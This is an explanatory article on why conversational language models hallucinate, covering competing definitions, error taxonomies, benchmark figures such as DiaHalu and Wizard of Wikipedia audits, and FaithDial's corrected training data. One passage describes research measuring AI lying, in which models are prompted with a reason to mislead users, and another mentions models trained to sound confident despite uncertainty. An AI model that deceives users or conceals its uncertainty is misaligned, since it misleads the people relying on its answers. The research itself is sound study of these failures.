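# Why conversational AI systems hallucinate, and how well benchmarks reveal the causes

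## What counts as a hallucination in a conversation

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer almost any message fluently, but some of their answers contain statements that are false or that conflict with what the user has told them. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to computer vision, where it meant useful invention, such as filling in the missing parts of an image. According to *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026), the sense of a fluent error came from machine translation, where a translation could read well but have nothing to do with the original sentence. The term is now used more broadly, and studies define it differently, so two hallucination rates may not count the same thing.

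A hallucination is a plausible statement that contains a factuality error or a faithfulness error. A factuality error conflicts with facts about the world. A faithfulness error conflicts with, or has no support in, the user's request, the conversation so far or a supplied document. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has two days in Australia and later asks where to begin. The chatbot answers, "With a full week, start in Sydney, the capital of Australia." Calling Sydney the capital is a factuality error, because the capital is Canberra. "A full week" is a faithfulness error, because the user said she had two days. A reader can find the first error with an atlas but needs the earlier messages to find the second.

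*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) bases its classification on this pair of terms, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses it.

### Contradicting the source and going beyond it

An older division comes from research on summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied programs that reduce a BBC news article to one sentence. They called an error intrinsic if the program had misused material from the article, and extrinsic if it had added material that the article lacks. Most later work follows the slightly different definitions of Ji and colleagues, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one can be neither verified nor refuted from it. The source may include the model's own words. For example, Cossio (2025),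 in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, counts it as an intrinsic hallucination when a summary gives a person's year of birth as 1980 and later as 1975.

"A full week" is intrinsic in this sense. The date of the Opera House is true but extrinsic, since nothing in the user's messages bears on it. Similarly, one summariser that Maynez and colleagues examined correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, though the article gave no year. But over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong in their study, in which annotators read 500 articles, each with four machine summaries and one by a journalist. That figure is a poor guide to current models, because the systems date from 2020 and those with the most pretraining already had the highest share of true additions. Researchers did not agree then on whether to tolerate true additions. Maynez and colleagues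 would accept one that improves the summary.

A more basic disagreement is about what a response should be checked against. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose separating hallucination from factuality altogether. They define an extrinsic hallucination as a statement inconsistent with the model's training data. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023, and a user asks it in December 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The answer "Tokyo" is out of date, but it isn't a hallucination under this definition. If a user instead gives the model a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and asks where the document places them, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the games did take place there. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction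 between hallucination and factuality.

Others go further. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts even a correct statement as a hallucination if no training text supports it. *Innovation* (2026) describes a mathematical framework, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. These definitions are hard to apply in practice because outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues, for example, have to assume that the data includes Wikipedia.

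Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, offer a way to sort these positions. They argue that any definition involves three choices: what counts as true, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes priority when two conflict. In their example, a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no address. A researcher who works on summaries would call that a hallucination, and one who works on general knowledge would not. Liu and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination only if the chosen reference makes it false. They label a claim "true" if the reference supports it and "unknown" if the reference cannot settle it. The Opera House date would therefore not be a hallucination, because it is true if the reference is the real world and unknown if the reference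 is only the conversation.

### Slips, lies and opinions

Hallucinations are hardest to distinguish from ordinary reasoning mistakes. If a model correctly reduces 2x + 3 = 11 to 2x = 8 but then concludes that x = 3, Huang and colleagues classify the error as a faithfulness hallucination, because the result conflicts with the model's own previous step. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, do the same with a mistake on an algebra puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reserve the word for plausible falsehoods and state that some errors are not hallucinations. Yet one of their examples is a counting error. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" in ten trials. A related model that spells the word out step by step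 gets the right answer, one, which suggests that DeepSeek-V3 lacked a skill more than a fact.

Liu and colleagues would reserve the term "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong picture of the world. They exclude errors that come from poor planning, and those where the model may register its own uncertainty but has been trained to sound sure. Their formal test seems unable to enforce the second exclusion, because it checks only whether a claim is false, regardless of whether the model registered any uncertainty.

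Studies may also disagree on whether an evasive answer is a hallucination. When a user asked how to make amphetamine and the reply described the drug instead, Ren and colleagues labelled the reply a hallucination. Huang and colleagues don't count replies that depart from an instruction for safety reasons, so their definition could exclude this one.

A lie requires more than a false statement. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a liar must believe the statement is false and intend the listener to accept it as true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise reserves the word "lie" for a speaker who has the correct answer. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) measures the difference between hallucination and lying by asking a model simple factual questions, first plainly and then with a prompt that gives the model a reason to mislead. It counts any wrong answer to the plain question as a hallucination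 and any wrong answer under the second prompt as a lie. The distinction therefore depends on whether the model had the right answer available, which a transcript does not show. Researchers dispute how far anyone can establish this.

A statement such as "no harbour is lovelier" is a matter of taste. Brunello classes a similar sentence, "All apples are delicious!", as an extrinsic hallucination because nothing in the supplied text supports it. Bang and colleagues exempt controversial statements for which the training data contain some evidence. It seems sensible not to count pure matters of taste as hallucinations, because no evidence could show them false. But claims about what people think can be checked, such as Huang and colleagues' example of a model asserting that the Eiffel Tower is widely recognised as the start of green architecture.

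### What a reply must be faithful to

In a conversation, the source varies with the kind of conversation. The examples here come from Ji and colleagues.

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, each reply should be based on a supplied passage of text. Researchers call a statement grounded when an identifiable source, such as a supplied text or a cited page, supports it. For example, one passage lists four tennis players, including Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal. A system that says its favourite is "Roger Nadal" has contradicted the passage. If it adds that Novak Djokovic has ranked in the world's top ten, the claim is true, but the passage doesn't support it.

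Task-oriented dialogue systems help users complete tasks such as booking a room, and the source is usually a database record. If a record lists the Pickwick Hotel at a moderate price and gives no city, a reply that calls the hotel expensive contains an intrinsic error, and a reply that places it in San Diego contains an extrinsic one. Researchers can count errors almost mechanically by adding the number of fields the reply leaves out to the number it adds without support, then dividing by the number of fields in the record.

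Open chat has no passage or record to check a reply against, but the reply must still fit the conversation so far, including what the system has said about itself. For example, a chatbot should not give one name in answer to "What is your name?" and another in answer to "May I ask your name?" Ji and colleagues found more tolerance for invention in open chat, since users also want to be entertained. They also judged it almost impossible to check facts there, because the systems of 2022 usually had no connection to outside sources. Current assistants often do have one, and they mix all three kinds of conversation. A user may chat, then upload a contract, then ask for a flight, and what the reply must be faithful to changes each time.

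### How a model produces a reply

A model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it processes the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Asking the same question twice can therefore produce different answers, and a mistake in one reply becomes part of the input for the next.

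Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in very large collections of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably act as an assistant. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, typically by training it on example requests with good responses and then using reinforcement learning to reward the kinds of reply people prefer.

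Many assistants can also search the web and add text from the pages they find to the conversation as another source. Search can supply a missing fact, but it also creates new opportunities for faithfulness errors. In an example from Brunello, the retrieved text gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres, or 1,083 feet, but the model answers that the tower is 1,083 metres tall.

### How benchmarks count

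A benchmark is a standard test. Generation benchmarks test a model on the answers it writes, which a person or another language model (a judge model) then grades. TruthfulQA, for instance, has 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. Detection benchmarks test how well a model or a classifier can tell which finished answers contain hallucinations.

Ren and colleagues built a detection benchmark from 400 real conversations with chatbots, each with two questions and two replies. Their annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 replies, or 31.4%. The conversations took place in 2023, so this rate applies to the models of that year. Earlier benchmarks such as HaluEval got many of their false answers by instructing a model to write them. These induced hallucinations are arguably closer to lies than to honest errors.

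This example illustrates four measures that are common in this work. Of 100 replies, 30 contain a hallucination. A detector flags 40 replies, 24 of them correctly.

- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 24/40, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector finds: 24/30, or 80%.
- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.69. It is high only when both are high.
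- Kappa measures agreement between annotators beyond chance. Let two people mark the replies, one choosing the 30 and the other the 40, with 24 in common. They agree on those 24 and on 54 that neither marked, so on 78%. Marking at random at the same rates, they would agree on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 54%. Kappa is (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

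Plain accuracy can mislead here. A detector that never flags anything would be correct on 70 of the 100 replies but find no hallucinations.

In the study by Ren and colleagues, three annotators independently labelled half of the conversations, and a single annotator labelled the other half. The three reached a kappa of 0.591, using a version of kappa for more than two annotators, and the average F1 between pairs was 0.738. The annotators were trained and had computer science degrees, but they still often disagreed about whether a reply contained a hallucination. If a detector reached an F1 of about 0.74 on these labels, it would agree with the annotators roughly as well as they agreed with each other, and small differences between detectors above that level would mean little.

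### Causes, correlates and symptoms

Researchers often call something a cause of hallucination when their evidence shows only that it is a correlate or a symptom. A factor is a cause if changing it alone changes how often a model hallucinates. A correlate rises and falls with hallucination, but changing it may have no effect, because another factor may drive both. A symptom is an effect of the hallucination or of whatever produced it. Symptoms can be very useful for detecting hallucinations, but changing them doesn't make a model hallucinate less.

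Huang and colleagues list rare knowledge among the causes, citing studies in which a model's accuracy correlates with the number of relevant documents in its pretraining data. The correlation alone doesn't establish a cause, because questions about obscure subjects may also be harder in other ways. To show a cause, a researcher has to remove documents on a subject, retrain the model and see whether its answers on that subject get worse. The effect of randomness in token selection is far easier to test, since anyone who runs the model can increase the randomness, change nothing else and count the errors.

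A low probability on the key words of an answer is more likely a symptom. Huang and colleagues describe detectors that use it as a warning sign, often with some success. But if a developer trained the chatbot from the Australian exchange to give "Sydney" a high probability as the capital, the warning would disappear and the answer would still be wrong.

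## How error categories sort hallucinations, and what they leave out

Researchers have divided hallucinations in dialogue into finer categories than factuality and faithfulness errors. They use these categories to count errors, and some hope that the kind of error also shows its cause. The main schemes come from work on different kinds of chatbot, so the same reply can get a different label in each.

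### Replies that rest on a passage

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, an annotator reads a passage and a reply and decides whether the passage supports the reply. For example, if a user asks who directed *The Dark Knight* and the passage says that Christopher Nolan did, the passage supports a reply that names him. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) uses five labels for these judgments, taken from an earlier scheme called BEGIN.

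- **Entailed:** the passage supports everything in the reply ("Christopher Nolan did").
- **Hallucinated:** the passage cannot confirm the reply ("I saw it three times").
- **Partly hallucinated:** the passage supports only some of the reply ("Christopher Nolan, and it's his best film").
- **Generic:** the reply conveys no facts ("I'm not sure about that").
- **Uncooperative:** the passage supports the reply, but the reply misleads or does not help ("The film has a director").

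This version has no separate label for contradictions. "Steven Spielberg directed it" is false and "Nolan also directed *Inception*" is true, but both count as hallucinations because the passage supports neither. Opinions and personal stories also count as hallucinations.

To separate such cases, Dziri and colleagues added a second set of labels for what a reply does in the conversation, taken from a coding system that the psychologist William Stiles published in 1992. Disclosure reveals the speaker's opinions, feelings or experiences ("I loved it"), and edification gives objective information ("It won two Oscars"). Advisement guides the listener ("See it in a cinema"), and confirmation expresses agreement, disagreement or a shared view ("I agree, it beats the sequel"). The other two labels are question and acknowledgement ("Oh, I see"). These labels distinguish an invented Oscar (edification)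 from an invented trip to the cinema (disclosure), which are both hallucinated, and a developer may well care more about the Oscar.

Annotators agreed less on the speech acts than on the BEGIN labels. On 200 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations between people, two linguists reached a kappa of 0.89 for the BEGIN labels and 0.78 for the speech acts. Crowdworkers reached 0.75 and 0.61. Dziri and colleagues designed the exercise to audit the conversations that developers were using to train chatbots.

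### Wrong names in a knowledge graph

Instead of a passage, some chatbots draw on a knowledge graph, a database of facts that each link two things by a relation, such as "*The Dark Knight*, directed by, Christopher Nolan". *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems* (Das, Saha and Srihari, 2023) divides these chatbots' errors into eight categories. It keeps the split between intrinsic and extrinsic errors and adds a measure of how close the wrong name is to the right one. In its examples, a user asks who directed *The Dark Knight*, and the chatbot gives something else instead of Nolan.

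| Category | What the chatbot names | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic-soft | Something similar that the relevant facts do not include | Steven Spielberg |
| Extrinsic-hard | Something of the same type but not similar | Joe Biden |
| Extrinsic-grouped | Something of a related type | Warner Bros. |
| Intrinsic-soft | Something closely related, taken from the facts | *The Dark Knight* |
| Intrinsic-hard | Something distantly related, taken from the facts | The United States, where Nolan is a citizen |
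| Intrinsic-repetitive | Something from the facts that came up earlier in the conversation | *Batman Begins* |

The remaining two categories, extrinsic and intrinsic history-corrupted errors, cover errors influenced by an earlier error in the conversation. For example, a chatbot might name Warner Bros. as the director after an earlier message called *Spider-Man* the sequel to *The Dark Knight Rises*.

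Das and colleagues had people label replies from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which they had trained further on conversations about films, music, sport and books. Extrinsic-soft errors were the most common kind, at 9% to 16% of replies depending on how the software chose tokens. Das and colleagues also trained classifiers to find errors they had inserted into conversations. The best F1 was 0.75 for extrinsic-soft errors and between 0.87 and 0.91 for each of the other categories. One would expect extrinsic-soft errors to be the hardest to detect, because a plausible wrong name for a film's director, such as Spielberg, is harder to spot than an implausible one, such as Joe Biden.

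### Three kinds of conflict

General-purpose assistants have no single source to check their answers against, so *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey that first appeared in 2023, sorts hallucinations by what they conflict with.

An input-conflicting hallucination departs from what the user supplied or asked for. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of a text about a friend called Hill, and the model calls him Lucas. A context-conflicting hallucination contradicts what the model wrote earlier, as when an answer about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, starts by naming Adam Silver and ends by naming his predecessor, Stern. A fact-conflicting hallucination contradicts established knowledge, as when the model gives the wrong name for the mother of King Afonso II of Portugal. Zhang and colleagues also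 put everything unverifiable in this group, though they acknowledge that others disagree. They don't count replies that are merely vague, incomplete, biased or evasive as hallucinations, such as answering "What is the capital of France?" with "The capital of a European country".

Later papers use the same three names with different meanings. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) defines a context-conflicting hallucination as one that contradicts information the user provided. Zhang and colleagues would call this input-conflicting. The older terms have also changed meaning. Cossio uses "extrinsic" for a conflict with the training data or with reality, but under the usual definition an extrinsic statement may well be true.

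### DiaHalu's five types

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DiaHalu*, built a detection benchmark out of whole conversations and sorted the errors into five types.

- **Non-factual:** the reply conflicts with the facts or brings in something that does not exist.
- **Incoherence:** the reply contradicts the speaker's own earlier words or the other speaker. In one example, an assistant says that the 101 bus runs every day and then that it does not run on Saturdays. The type also takes in "contextually inappropriate" replies and other inconsistencies.
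- **Irrelevance:** the reply leaves the topic or misreads the question.
- **Overreliance:** the reply takes a false or unanswerable statement seriously. One speaker says that his father is a policeman and so works in a barber shop, and the other answers that being a policeman in a barber shop requires skill.
- **Reasoning error:** any error in a conversation about a mathematical problem, such as dividing 16.043 by 4.211 and getting 3.5 instead of about 3.81.

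Chen and colleagues produced the conversations by giving two copies of the same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, a topic and instructions and having them talk for six to ten rounds. The topics came from records of hotel bookings and bus enquiries, invented personalities, school mathematics and question sets such as TruthfulQA. In the conversations about knowledge and tasks, one copy played the user. People read that copy's messages, rewrote any that did not sound human and had the models continue from there. Annotators then labelled only the assistant's replies. In chit-chat and mathematics, Chen and colleagues left both speakers largely uncorrected.

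The annotators, researchers in linguistics and language processing, labelled about 50 conversations of each kind and settled the difficult cases with outside experts before labelling the rest. The benchmark has 1,103 conversations, of which 476 (43.16%) contain at least one hallucination. The columns to the right of the rate show how the labels divide among the types.

| Conversation | Number | With a hallucination | Non-factual | Incoherence | Irrelevance | Overreliance | Reasoning error |
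|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 371 | 46.36% | 64.3% | 16.5% | 11.5% | 7.7% | – |
| Task-oriented | 210 | 35.71% | 35.5% | 38.2% | 18.4% | 7.9% | – |
| Chit-chat | 263 | 37.64% | 28.6% | 32.4% | 29.5% | 9.5% | – |
| Reasoning | 259 | 50.19% | – | – | – | – | 97.7% |

Chen and colleagues call the first group "knowledge-grounded", but the models were given no passage to draw on and answered from what they had learned in training, so it's unsurprising that factual errors dominate there. In task-oriented conversations, where an assistant has to keep track of times, prices and earlier answers, incoherence was slightly more common than factual error. In chit-chat, the models wandered off topic about as often as they got a fact wrong. The 97.7% figure for reasoning conversations is not very informative, because the definition of a reasoning error covers every error in such a conversation.

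The overall rate of 43.16% depends on how Chen and colleagues built the dataset, so it does not estimate how often chatbots hallucinate. They generated about 4,000 conversations, discarded those that broke the format or the instructions, and then removed near-duplicates to balance the conversations with and without hallucinations. The rate also counts whole conversations, which average about seven rounds, so the share of individual replies with an error would be much lower. The models date from 2023.

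The annotators reached a kappa of 0.8842, far above the 0.591 that Ren and colleagues reported for real chatbot conversations. But the higher figure measures only agreement on whether a conversation contained a hallucination, not on its type. Chen and colleagues also calculated it after annotators had discussed and corrected mismatched labels, so it may overstate how well people would agree independently.

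Some labels look doubtful. In a sample conversation from the benchmark, the assistant calls Pluto a dwarf planet in the Kuiper Belt, a region of the outer solar system, and later confirms that Pluto is in the solar system. Both statements are true, but the benchmark labels the second as incoherence for contradicting the first. In the same conversation, the assistant gives the average distance between Neptune and Pluto as 4.5 billion kilometres. That reply has no error label, although Chen and colleagues put the distance at about 3.5 billion elsewhere in the paper.

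Models of the time did poorly as detectors. GPT-4 had the best F1, 0.50, or 0.53 with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 0.44 for random guessing. Its precision was 0.75 but its recall was only 0.38, so it missed most of the conversations that contained hallucinations. When it also had to name the type, its F1 was 0.56 for reasoning errors, 0.29 for non-factual errors and about 0.05 for both irrelevance and overreliance. Chen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness errors are harder for models to recognise. That is plausible, but the percentages imply that the benchmark has only about 30 cases of overreliance, and debatable labels would also lower the scores.

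### One question, three replies

The schemes disagree most clearly when they sort the same replies. Suppose a passage says that Christopher Nolan, who studied English literature, directed *The Dark Knight* (2008), the sequel to *Batman Begins* (2005). A user asks who directed *The Dark Knight* and how long after *Batman Begins* it came out. One reply might add a true fact that isn't in the passage, another might repeat the passage without answering the question, and a third might subtract the years incorrectly.

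| Scheme | "Christopher Nolan, who also directed *Inception*" | "Nolan studied English literature" | "It came out four years later" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziri and colleagues | Partly hallucinated | Uncooperative | Hallucinated |
| Das and colleagues | Extrinsic, unless the graph links Nolan to *Inception* | No error | No obvious category |
| Zhang and colleagues | Probably input-conflicting | Input-conflicting, if the model misread the question | Input-conflicting or fact-conflicting |
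| Chen and colleagues | No error | Irrelevance | Reasoning error in a mathematical conversation, otherwise non-factual or incoherence |
| Liu and colleagues | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |

Whether a true addition counts as a hallucination depends on what the reply has to stay within. Zhang and colleagues gave a model several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan his mentor returned to. They call its answer a clear input-conflicting hallucination because the paragraphs name no temple, and they don't discuss whether the answer was true. Das and colleagues are less strict in practice. In their instructions to annotators, they present as correct a reply that mentions *Inception*, although neither of the two facts shown mentions the film.

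The irrelevant reply contains no false statement, so Liu and colleagues classify this kind of failure as an instruction-following error rather than a hallucination. On their account, the model represents the world correctly, but its reply does not address the goal.

The wrong subtraction has no agreed category either. *Hallucination-aware Optimization for Large Language Model-empowered Communications* (2024) describes a similar error, in which a user asks how many times the letter t appears in "Artificial Intelligence". The model first responds with an account of the branches of AI, which the paper classes as input-conflicting. When the user rephrases the question, the model understands it but gives the wrong number, which the paper classes as fact-conflicting. Under DiaHalu's rules, the same miscount would be a reasoning error if the conversation was about mathematics and probably a non-factual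 error if it was about films.

A developer who collected these three replies from one chatbot could therefore count one hallucination under Liu and colleagues' definition, two under the BEGIN labels, and three under a broad reading of the three-way split.

### What the categories leave out

None of these schemes has a category for a wrong answer that the model hedges. "It was Steven Spielberg" and "I'm not certain, but it may have been Steven Spielberg" would usually get the same label, although the hedge gives the user a reason to check. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that only confident errors should count as hallucinations. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the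 papers' first authors. Of these, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. The survey is small, but it suggests that researchers fail to make the distinction more from habit than from disagreement. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) had earlier reviewed fourteen databases in *AI Hallucinations* and also found that researchers used the term inconsistently.

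Categories also turn a matter of degree into a yes or no. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a report on a hallucination detection competition, describes hallucination as a gradient on which people draw the line in different places. The best systems misclassified about one item in six, and on ambiguous items they may have done no better than guessing.

A fixed list can also miss kinds of error that nobody foresaw. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (Petrak, Tran and Gurevych, 2025) reports that language models struggle to find dialogue errors that their instructions do not describe, and that new kinds can appear whenever developers update a chatbot or users change their habits. The paper introduces a system that groups similar faulty conversations and has a model define each new group. In tests that withheld some known error types during training, the system identified those types up to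 8 percentage points more accurately than the alternatives, which included GPT-4o.

Assistants that act on a user's behalf produce errors that fit the dialogue schemes badly. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user tells an assistant to click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The form has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons, but the assistant says it will click "Submit" and tries to. The three-way split can loosely classify this as a conflict with the input, but it would not distinguish an assistant that invents a button from one that identifies the buttons correctly and presses the wrong one. Liu and colleagues count only the invented button as a hallucination.

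### Whether a category reveals a cause

Chen and colleagues suggest that statistics on error types will help researchers explore where hallucinations come from. The main difficulty is that annotators assign most of these labels by reading the text, and different causes can produce the same text.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a false claim that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. This error is non-factual in DiaHalu's terms and fact-conflicting in those of Zhang and colleagues, whatever its cause. The model's training data may have ended before the announcement, or may have included it along with many articles predicting that Murakami would win. The model may even have given Fosse the highest probability, but random token selection led to the wrong answer. A web search might fix the first problem, and less randomness would help only with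 the last. Dziri and colleagues also offer several possible explanations for the unsupported replies in their study, including noisy training conversations, random token selection and biases from internet text, and they leave it to later work to separate them.

A single cause can also produce several labels. Das and colleagues had the same model write 200 replies with each of four methods of choosing tokens. When the software always took the most probable token, 21.1% of the replies contained a hallucination. When it chose at random from the smallest set of top-ranked tokens that made up half of the total probability, 36.9% did. Nothing else about the model had changed, so the method was a cause of the difference. Six of the eight categories became more common and two became rarer, although several of these changes amount to only a few replies.

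A change in training can move replies from one category to another. Dziri and colleagues compared GPT-2 with CTRL, a version of it trained further to keep its replies objective and close to the passage. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 81.2% of GPT-2's replies and 36.0% of CTRL's were wholly or partly hallucinated. But uncooperative replies, which a count of hallucinations alone would miss, rose from 3.6% to 42.0%, mostly because CTRL copied long stretches of the passage whether or not they suited the conversation.

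Das and colleagues' category of history-corrupted errors is an exception, because its definition includes a cause. An annotator can see that an earlier message contains an error, but not whether it influenced the later message. To find out, a researcher would have to correct the earlier message and run the model again.

Defenders of categories can reply that a label is useful even without identifying a cause, as long as it rules some causes out or makes them less likely. For example, a gap in the training data is unlikely to explain why the assistant says the 101 bus runs every day and then denies that it runs on Saturdays, since it could have repeated its first answer without knowing anything about buses. A developer would sensibly first check whether the earlier reply was still in the model's input and whether the system had looked up a different timetable the second time. For a wrong name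 for Afonso II's mother, the developer would start with what the model had learned. The experiment by Das and colleagues also gives this reply some support. With the more random method, intrinsic errors rose from 11% to 26% of all hallucinations, so the mix of categories partly reflected the cause.

Kim and colleagues provide stronger evidence, with categories based on a test rather than the wording of one reply. When a model gets a question wrong, they repeat the question in up to 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and degrees of randomness. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. The term comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, the error is a confabulation. If the model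 is never right but expresses doubt at least once, they do not count the error as a hallucination.

Kim and colleagues sorted the wrong answers that two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, gave to factual questions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. The researchers then tested existing methods for detecting and correcting hallucinations. Seven methods that rely on signs of uncertainty corrected, on average, 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that gave the model outside information corrected about 20% of the confabulations.

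The categories seem to have predicted something that was not already part of their definition. The result could look circular, because a confabulation is by definition an error that rephrasing cannot fix, so methods that work by rephrasing are bound to fail on it. Kim and colleagues answer that the methods saw only the original question, and that the gap also appeared with methods that do no rephrasing.

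It is less clear that the categories separate errors by cause. An error counts as a semantic illusion if even one answer in 30 is correct, and the typical question in that group got a correct answer from only 17% of the paraphrases with Gemma and 13% with Llama. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. The categories also depend heavily on the instructions. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% of errors to 4%, and most of them became expressions of uncertainty. Outside information corrected only a fifth of confabulations, far fewer than expected if they come from missing knowledge. Kim and colleagues suggest that the methods often failed to supply the fact the model lacked. Giving the model that fact and asking the question again would test this explanation.

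## The view that flawed training conversations are to blame

A language model trained on conversations learns to reply as the people in them did. Around 2020, researchers trained many knowledge-grounded chatbots on conversations in which people often ignored the passage they were given. In one example from Wizard of Wikipedia, the passage describes surfing. One person asks, "Do you surf?" and the other answers that they love it. A person can truthfully say so, but a chatbot that learns to reply this way will claim a hobby it cannot have. On this view, the problem is the examples rather than the training method, so developers should fix the conversations before they redesign the models.

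### What people wrote

Dziri and colleagues audited three collections of English-language conversations to find out how common such replies were. In Wizard of Wikipedia, a "wizard" with a short extract from Wikipedia answers a curious "apprentice". In CMU-DoG, people discuss a film using part of its Wikipedia article. In TopicalChat, they talk about many subjects using facts from Wikipedia, Reddit and news articles. Two linguists applied the BEGIN labels to 200 replies from each collection. They judged 62.0% of the replies in Wizard of Wikipedia to be wholly or partly hallucinated, 66.5% in CMU-DoG and 63.9% in TopicalChat.

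The BEGIN labels also count unsupported opinions, personal stories and true facts as hallucinations, so the figure of over 60% is not the share of replies that were false. The linguists did not check how many of the unsupported facts were wrong. Disclosure, which covers the opinions and stories, was the most common type, making up between 50.9% and 61.5% of hallucinations depending on the collection. In Wizard of Wikipedia, 42.3% of all replies mixed supported and unsupported material, while only 19.7% were wholly hallucinated.

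Crowdworkers then labelled 4,000 more replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and found a higher rate, 74.4%. The linguists' sample of 200 replies has a margin of error of about seven points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The crowdworkers may have been stricter.

An unsupported reply can be a bad training example even if it is true. A person who adds a fact from memory usually has some reason to believe it, but a chatbot that learns from this example to go beyond the passage may add claims with no such basis.

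### What the models added

If models only copied their examples, they would hallucinate about as often as the people in those examples did. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned three existing models, training them further on each collection. GPT-2 read the passage and the conversation as one text, while DoHA processed them separately. CTRL, the modified GPT-2, was trained with extra markers showing how objective each reply was and how closely it followed the passage. When CTRL wrote replies, the researchers set the markers for objective, well-supported text. The same two linguists labelled the models' replies to 200 test items from each collection.

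| Replies written by | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

*Share of replies wholly or partly hallucinated.*

GPT-2 hallucinated more often than people did, by 15 to 19 percentage points, which Dziri and colleagues call amplification. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 66.0% of its replies also had no support at all, compared with 19.7% of people's replies.

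The evidence for amplification is weaker for the other two models. With samples of 200, a gap of less than about nine points could be due to chance, and DoHA clearly exceeded the human rate only on TopicalChat. The human replies also came from the training portion of each collection and the models' replies from the test portion, so differences between them may explain some of the gap.

CTRL's result on Wizard of Wikipedia counts against a simple version of the data view, because CTRL was trained on the same conversations as GPT-2 and hallucinated less than half as often. But the lower rate came with the uncooperative, mostly copied replies described earlier, which made up 42.0% of CTRL's total. Only 19.5% of CTRL's replies were both supported and cooperative, compared with 24.1% of the human ones.

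Dziri and colleagues measured how often people and models hallucinated, but they did not test why models did so more. Besides random token selection and biases from internet text, they suggest two possible reasons:

- **Exposure bias:** during training, a model predicts each word from earlier words that a person wrote. In use, it continues from its own words, so one mistake can lead to another.
- **Maximum likelihood training:** this standard method pushes a model to give high probability to every reply in its training data, including the bad ones. A few noisy examples may therefore do a lot of damage.

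The experiment by Das and colleagues supports the conjecture about token selection, because increasing randomness alone produced more hallucinations. The audit doesn't settle the other conjectures. It also can't show that the human replies caused the models' hallucinations, because it included no model trained on clean conversations.

### What corrected conversations changed

*FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) provided that comparison. Crowdworkers rewrote conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia so that the passage supported what the wizard said. They had to paraphrase the passage instead of copying it. If the passage did not answer the apprentice's question, the wizard had to admit this and offer something relevant from it. In the surfing conversation, the new wizard says it cannot surf because it is a bot, then describes what surfers do.

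The workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies. They also changed 28.1% of the apprentice's messages, which would otherwise have responded to things the wizard no longer said. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful to the passage, compared with 20.9% of the originals.

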